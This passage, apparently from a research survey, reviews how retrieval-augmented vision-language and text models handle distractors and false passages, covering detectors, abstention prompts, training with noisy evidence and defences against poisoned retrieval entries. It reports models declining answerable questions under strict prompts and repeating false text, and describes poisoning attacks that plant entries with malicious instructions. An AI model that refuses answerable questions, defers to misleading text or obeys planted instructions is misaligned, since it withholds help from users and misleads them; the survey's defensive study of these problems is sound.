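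Won and colleagues partly address this by removing each of the five documents in turn and running the Sieve again. If the Sieve accepts a smaller set, the Sage answers from it. On 113 sets that the Sieve had flagged in one dataset, this raised accuracy from 24.7% to 86.7%. However, if two planted documents support the same false answer, removing either one still leaves the other.

The Sieve may have learned to recognise machine-written text as well as contradictions, which would make it less useful against errors written by people. It was trained on 418 answerable sets and 396 sets with a conflicting document written by a language model. Without medical training data, it rejected 50% of medical sets with a conflicting document and 63% of those with a document about another subject, yet accepted 95% of the sets that simply lacked the answer. Documents about another subject do not contradict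 the true answer, so a detector of contradictions should not reject them.

Training on fewer than 200 examples from the medical dataset raised the system's detection of conflicting documents to 76%. The system is also sensitive to the number of documents. On one dataset, system accuracy was 79.6% with five documents, the number used in training, but about 66% with three and 67% with seven.

A version for visual question answering would also need to examine the photograph. The Carrow article is consistent with itself and with the Aldmere article, and only the photograph shows which of the two dams the user is asking about.

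## Do stricter prompts or robust training help?

Stricter prompts reduce wrong answers mainly because models then answer fewer questions. Training on distractors has made small text-only models more accurate, but there is little evidence yet that it protects vision-language models from false passages.

### Four levels of strictness

Moratelli and colleagues gave four models the same questions from VLM-DeflectionBench under four prompts. One prompt has no instruction about declining. The soft prompt adds, "You may abstain if necessary." The moderate prompt, which they used for their main results, tells the model to answer only if it is confident. The severe prompt tells it to refuse unless it is completely certain.

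The table gives results for three of the models. Each cell lists the percentages of questions answered correctly, answered wrongly and declined, in that order.

| Model | Prompt | Realistic (gold plus two distractors) | Adversarial (distractors only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | No instruction | 57.7 / 25.4 / 16.9 | 2.2 / 40.2 / 57.6 |
| | Soft | 51.0 / 21.7 / 27.3 | 1.7 / 29.0 / 69.3 |
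| | Moderate | 23.5 / 14.9 / 61.6 | 0.6 / 15.6 / 83.8 |
| | Severe | 9.2 / 0.9 / 89.9 | 0.2 / 1.6 / 98.2 |
| Keye-1.5 8B | No instruction | 58.7 / 36.6 / 4.7 | 4.1 / 74.9 / 21.0 |
| | Soft | 56.9 / 34.3 / 8.8 | 3.2 / 59.7 / 37.2 |
| | Moderate | 56.0 / 34.2 / 9.8 | 3.1 / 53.1 / 43.8 |
| | Severe | 36.2 / 20.9 / 42.9 | 1.5 / 21.3 / 77.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | No instruction | 37.7 / 10.3 / 52.0 | 0.6 / 11.9 / 87.5 |
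| | Soft | 38.1 / 9.9 / 52.0 | 0.8 / 12.2 / 87.0 |
| | Moderate | 32.1 / 8.5 / 59.4 | 0.7 / 11.0 / 88.3 |
| | Severe | 32.0 / 5.7 / 62.3 | 0.7 / 7.1 / 92.2 |

With only distractors in the prompt, Mistral's deflection rate rose from 57.6% to 98.2%, which is close to ideal. But when the prompt also included the gold evidence, its accuracy fell from 57.7% to 9.2%. Distractors were not the main reason for this caution, because accuracy with gold evidence alone fell almost as far, from 66.2% to 13.3%.

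Claude Opus 4 changed much less in both conditions, partly because it already declined so often. But without any documents, the change in wording raised its deflection rate from 32.7% to 97.8%.

The moderate-prompt results for Mistral and Claude in the realistic condition conflict with the breakdown by source. If the recalculated accuracies of about 34% for Mistral and 41% for Claude are right, Mistral's decline is more gradual and Claude does best with the moderate prompt. These figures do not affect the comparison between no instruction and the severe prompt.

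### Caution and discernment

A model can become more cautious without getting better at telling good evidence from bad. In the realistic condition, the severe prompt lowered Keye's share of correct answers by 22.5 percentage points and its share of wrong answers by 15.7. Of the questions Keye still answered, it got 63.4% right, compared with 61.6% with no instruction, so it was withholding correct answers about as readily as wrong ones.

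Signal detection theory, which separates caution from discernment, gives a rough measure for every model. Suppose that a model has some degree of doubt about each question and declines when the doubt exceeds a threshold. Suppose also that doubt follows a bell curve in each condition, with a higher average when the prompt contains only distractors. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is

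d′ = z(D_A) − z(D_R),

where D_A and D_R are the deflection rates in the adversarial and realistic conditions, and z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A prompt that only lowers the threshold raises both deflection rates and leaves d′ unchanged.

For Keye, d′ is −0.806 + 1.675 ≈ 0.87 with no instruction and 0.745 + 0.179 ≈ 0.92 with the severe prompt. Claude's value goes from 1.10 to 1.11, and Mistral's falls from 1.15 to 0.82. A value of 1 is modest, because given one question with gold evidence and one without, the model's uncertainty would be higher for the second only about 76% of the time.

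The fourth model, Ovis2 16B, improved from 0.75 to 1.11, although the first value is imprecise because it rests on a deflection rate of just 1.0%. The moderate prompt also helped Ovis2 when gold evidence was present. Its accuracy rose from 57.9% to 61.1% and its hallucination rate fell from 41.1% to 35.2%, so a mild instruction can help. For the other three models, the threshold explains most of their results.

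Whether a lower threshold is an improvement depends on how often the search fails. Let m be the share of questions for which the search returns only distractors. Mistral's truthfulness, its accuracy minus its hallucination rate, is 32.3 in the realistic condition and −38.0 in the adversarial condition when it has no instruction. With the severe prompt, the scores are 8.3 and −1.4. The two prompts are equally good when

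32.3(1 − m) − 38.0m = 8.3(1 − m) − 1.4m,

which gives m ≈ 0.40. For Keye, the break-even share is only about 0.12.

If m were 0.5, roughly the failure rate of image search on Encyclopedic-VQA, the severe prompt would give all four models their best truthfulness scores. But Mistral would score only about 3.5, barely above the zero a system would get by refusing every question.

### When a passage supports a false answer

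Unlike most distractors in VLM-DeflectionBench, a counterfactual passage seems to contain the answer. Setiawan built a text-only benchmark, GRAB-RAG, to test whether instructions to abstain still work with such passages.

The benchmark has 1,000 questions. Half come from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and half from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one passage. Each prompt contains five passages. In the misleading condition, a program finds the answer in a gold passage and replaces it with something similar, usually another name of the same type. For example, a passage about who sang "I'm Gonna Run Away from You" names Anne Archer instead of Tami Lynn. The other four passages are hard negatives that lack the answer. The program could make a clean swap for 532 questions.

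Setiawan tested Phi-4-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with three prompts and two checks that use a second answer given without documents. The table averages the results over the three models and two datasets. The last column shows how often a model abstained when two of the five passages were hard negatives, counting only questions it had answered correctly with gold passages alone.

| Policy | Answers despite a false passage | Answers with gold passages only | Abstains on questions it can answer |
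|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction to abstain | 58.2% | 91.7% | 2.2% |
| Abstain if the passages lack the information | 41.6% | 79.3% | 8.7% |
| Reason about the passages first, then decide | 37.8% | 78.5% | 11.5% |
| Abstain if the two answers differ | 13.3% | 33.4% | 55.7% |
| Abstain if a passage contradicts the remembered answer | 14.0% | 54.7% | 51.4% |

With the explicit instruction, the models answered at most 1% of questions when the passages lacked the answer. When one passage supported a false answer, they answered between 13.6% (Phi on HotpotQA) and 74.3% (Llama on Natural Questions). Only 3% of the answers to misleading prompts were correct. Setiawan's explanation is that the instruction makes the model check whether the passages contain enough information, and an edited passage does, even though the information is wrong.

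Step-by-step reasoning added little, lowering the average from 41.6% to 37.8%. The whole improvement came from Phi, whose rate on Natural Questions fell from 43.1% to 25.7%. Llama's rate stayed at 74.3% on that dataset and rose from 27.9% to 30.9% on HotpotQA. When the model has no other source to compare with, nothing in the passages shows that the name was swapped, however long the model reasons.

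The two checks use the model's memory as such a source. Comparing the two answers reduced responses to false passages to 13.3%, but it also made the models abstain on about half of the questions they could answer correctly from gold passages. The last check in the table, which uses an entailment model to look for contradictions, let more good answers through but failed when the model's memory contained the same false answer as the passage.

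HotpotQA was easier for all three models, perhaps because a swapped name can break the chain of facts that connects the passages. An audit found that 13% of 200 sampled swaps were faulty, which may have made some passages easier to reject. The models were small, compressed versions, and Setiawan does not claim that larger ones would behave the same way. Even so, the result is a reason to doubt that Keye's deflection rate with the severe prompt would stay high if a sentence gave Aldmere dam a height of 67 metres. The severe prompt requires certainty as well as sufficient information, so it might do better than Setiawan's instruction, but a fluent false sentence may also make a model more certain.

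### Telling the model to trust the image

A prompt can instead tell the model which source to believe. Lai and Huang tested this in their study of contextual sycophancy, using their images of strange scenes, each paired with a false sentence. Their standard prompt tells the model to prioritize the image if it conflicts with the text. A stronger version also warns that the text may be misleading or wrong. A third prompt gives a similar warning and asks the model to compare the image and text step by step. The table shows accuracy on 499 images.

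| Model | Standard prompt | Stronger warning | Step-by-step comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 7.9% | 50.5% | 48.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.7% | 80.8% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3-VL Thinking | 41.7% | 62.3% | 55.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.3% | 71.3% | 65.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 49.3% | 68.3% | 39.5% |
| Qwen3-VL Instruct | 77.8% | 76.0% | 55.5% |

The stronger warning helped five of the six models by 14 to 43 points. Asking for a step-by-step comparison worked less well than the stronger warning for every model, and less well than the standard prompt for three. Lai and Huang suggest that free-form reasoning lets models rationalize the false text.

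A prompt's structure seems to matter more than how strongly it warns the model. GPT-5.1 reached 48.5% accuracy when told that the text might be entirely fabricated, no better than with the milder warning. It reached 73.5% when told to list what the image shows and what the text claims, then state whether they conflict. This was the best single-call prompt, but hiding the text until the model had described the image worked better.

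These gains may not carry over to other false text. When GPT-4o wrote the sentences for a small sample of 100 of the images, the stronger warning raised GPT-5.1's accuracy from 68% to 84%. But it lowered Gemini's from 89% to 80%, Qwen3-VL Instruct's from 84% to 78% and Kimi's from 88% to 83%. A developer would have to test the warning on the particular model and the kind of text it will receive.

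The published results for this warning all involve false text, so they don't measure how much the warning hurts performance when the text is correct. The harm could be large in a retrieval system, where most passages may be true and the photograph often lacks the answer.

### Training with irrelevant and noisy images

Prompts leave the model unchanged. *MLLM Is a Strong Reranker* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attempt to train a vision-language model to cope with distractors. Its system, RagVL, answers written questions from retrieved pictures. It combines a reranker with "noise-injected training" of the model that writes the answer.

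RagVL adds part of its noise to the training data. Each WebQA question needs one or two pictures. When a question needs only one, RagVL adds a hard negative, so every training example has two pictures and the model has to identify which are relevant.

The rest of the method changes how much each word of the correct answer counts in training. RagVL makes a distorted copy v* of a picture v by repeatedly adding Gaussian noise, which is random variation drawn from a bell curve. The model then scores the next word y_i of the correct answer with each version:

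w_i = logit(y_i | v) − logit(y_i | v*).

A logit is the model's raw score for a word before it converts the scores into probabilities. A large w_i means that the word depends on what the picture shows. After smoothing these weights to w̃_i, RagVL uses the loss

L_i = −(w̃_i / Σ_k w̃_k) · log p(y_i | v, question, earlier words).

Suppose the correct answer is "red bus". Noise in the image lowers the score of "red" from 6 to 2 and the score of "bus" from 5 to 4, so their weights are 4 and 1. Ignoring smoothing, "red" gets 80% of the total weight and "bus" gets 20%. The model therefore learns more from "red", the word that depends more on a clear picture.

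RagVL's training should help with irrelevant pictures and with answers based on habit. It includes no passages that contradict a picture, so it gives the model no direct practice with counterfactual text. RagVL also improves the evidence by reranking it, so the whole system's scores don't reflect the training alone.

### Fine-tuning on the most distracting passages

Amiraz and colleagues studied which distractors are worth training on in text-only question answering. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B on 800 questions with five passages each, choosing the passages in three ways. "Retrieve" takes the top five search results, and "Rerank" takes the top five after reranking. In "Hard", half the examples contain one relevant passage and four distractors with the highest distracting-effect scores, and the other half contain five such distractors.

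The test questions came from four datasets, only one of which supplied training data. The table shows average accuracy across the four, split by whether the prompt contained a relevant passage.

| Model | Training | With a relevant passage | Without one | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | None | 60% | 21% | 46% |
| | Retrieve | 64% | 20% | 48% |
| | Rerank | 62% | 19% | 46% |
| | Hard | 65% | 31% | 53% |
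| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 65% | 20% | 48% |
| | Retrieve | 71% | 31% | 56% |
| | Rerank | 71% | 32% | 57% |
| | Hard | 69% | 40% | 58% |

Training on hard passages gave both models their highest overall average, and most of the improvement came from questions without a relevant passage. On questions with a relevant passage, the 8B model did slightly worse after training on hard passages than after training on ordinary ones.

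A third of the test prompts used the same selection method as the hard training set, which gave training on that set an advantage. But Amiraz and colleagues also found large gains with the other selection methods on questions without a relevant passage, so this similarity does not explain all of the improvement.

The training also teaches the model to ignore the passages and answer from memory, rather than deflect, when all five are distractors, because the target is still the true answer. This helps when the model knows the answer but could produce more false answers when it doesn't, and the experiment did not count wrong answers and refusals separately. VLM-DeflectionBench would be a hard test for a model trained this way, because most models have no stored answers to its questions.

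### Do stronger models need complex training?

Ding, Tao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting Robust RAG*, another text-only study, that choosing distractors carefully may become less important as models improve. They fine-tuned older and newer Llama and Qwen models on various kinds of evidence, including gold passages, top-ranked passages, random retrieved passages and passages from other questions. They also tried two adversarial losses, which penalize the model when it does much better with some evidence than with other evidence.

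Ding and colleagues' main example is TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Across four ways of choosing passages, the best and worst exact-match scores differed by 7.4 points for Llama 2 7B and 2.5 points for Llama 3 8B, which they report as relative differences of 14.65% and 4.36%. When the comparison also includes passages from other questions and the adversarial losses, the gap is still 7.4 points for Llama 2 but rises to 6.4 for Llama 3. However, Llama 3's lowest score in that comparison comes from one of the adversarial losses, so its wider gap doesn't support using complex methods.

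Simply fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on random retrieved passages raised its average exact match score on four datasets from 34.8% to 48.3%. The best method, which used only the top-ranked passage, reached 49.2%. Some of the gain over the original model probably comes from learning the expected answer format, because exact match penalizes extra words. Random retrieved passages also include real distractors, so even this simple method exposes the model to them.

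In a comparison of models from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, training on gold passages worked better for models up to about 3 billion parameters, while training on random passages worked better for larger ones. Ding and colleagues attribute this to the larger models' greater robustness.

The results from Amiraz and colleagues fit the trend. Training on hard passages beat the better conventional training set by about 5 points on the 3B Llama model and by less than 2 points on the 8B model. But two models are too few to establish how the gain changes with capability. The passages in Ding and colleagues' experiment were also ordinary search results, with no deliberately false claims. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a much newer model than any of these, still repeated a false caption on about a third of the questions in GIB-200K. Greater robustness to irrelevant passages may not protect models much against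 counterfactual ones.

### Reinforcement learning and adversaries

Fine-tuning usually teaches a model to reproduce given answers, while reinforcement learning rewards good answers that the model produces itself, so training can respond to the model's current mistakes. In 2025, *Knowledge-based Visual Question Answer with Multimodal Processing, Retrieval and Filtering* used reinforcement learning to teach a vision-language model to work with retrieval. For text-only systems, *RAGOCR* (2026) describes an earlier method, RAG-RL, that rewards a model for separating relevant passages from distractors.

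Bao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Multimodal Large Language Models*, added an opponent. Their distractors are objects inside the image, such as a canister placed near a phone and a bottle when the question is about where the phone is. Nothing comes from a search index. The method, called AOT, alternates between two models:

1. An image-editing model, the attacker, changes a picture. It earns a reward of 1 if the vision-language model then answers wrongly twice, 0.2 if the edit is valid but fails to cause two errors, and 0 if it alters the objects in the question too much.
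2. The vision-language model, the defender, attempts each edited picture ten times. AOT keeps the pictures that it gets right three to seven times, which are neither too easy nor too hard.
3. The defender trains on these pictures, earning 0.8 for a correct answer and another 0.2 for the right format.
4. The attacker trains against the improved defender, and the cycle repeats.

After three rounds, Qwen2.5-VL 7B's accuracy rose from 71.0% to 80.3% on VStar, a test of fine visual detail, and from 64.1% to 72.4% on HRBench-4K, a test with high-resolution images. Reinforcement learning on unedited pictures gave 74.8% on VStar and 71.8% on HRBench-4K. The attacker therefore accounts for more than half of the gain on VStar but less than one point on HRBench-4K. The difficulty filter also helped, with second-round accuracy on VStar reaching 77.3% with the filter and 73.1% when training used only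 the hardest pictures.

An extra object in a photograph makes the true answer harder to see, while a retrieved distractor can supply a false answer that isn't in the photograph. Training on photographs with an extra object, such as the canister, might help a model recognize the grassy dam at Aldmere, but it would not teach the model to question a passage about the dam's height.

Adversarial training for retrieval systems has focused on the parts that select the evidence. In *DSPrompt*, Liu, Lai and colleagues (2026) trained a retriever to rank planted entries lower by keeping its original parameters fixed and adding "soft prompts", sets of trainable numbers inserted into each layer. During training, an automated attacker repeatedly creates new entries by making tiny changes to an image and attaching a description that contains a malicious instruction. Training then adjusts the soft prompts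 to lower the rank of those entries while keeping genuine ones near the top.

On InfoSeek, DSPrompt reduced the success rate of a Poisoned-MRAG attack from 60% to 12%, although its training had not included that attack. On WebQA, it reduced the success rate of MM-PoisonRAG's untargeted attack from 87% to 0.64%. But it preserved normal retrieval on WebQA less well than an older defence, scoring 69.5% against 74.7%.

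DSPrompt makes the retriever less sensitive to the hidden image changes that make an irrelevant entry look relevant. It would probably not protect against a false sentence about Aldmere beside a genuine photograph of the reservoir, because that entry looks relevant without any such changes.

*Bridging the Semantic-Utility Gap in Multimodal RAG via Generator-in-the-Loop Alignment* (2026) trains a reranker according to whether the answering model gets the question right with the selected evidence. A false passage that resembles the question therefore counts against the reranker if it leads to a wrong answer. As with any reranker, the training has to generalize to false claims that were not in the training data.

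As of early December 2026, no published work seems to use reinforcement learning to train a vision-language model against passages written to mislead it. AOT's method could be adapted by replacing the image editor with a model that writes false passages. The hard part would be deciding how to reward the defender when it has only those passages. If only the correct answer earned a reward, the defender would learn to guess whenever it didn't know the answer from memory. A reward for declining to answer would discourage guessing, but if it were too large, the defender might refuse good evidence, as Mistral did with the severe prompt.
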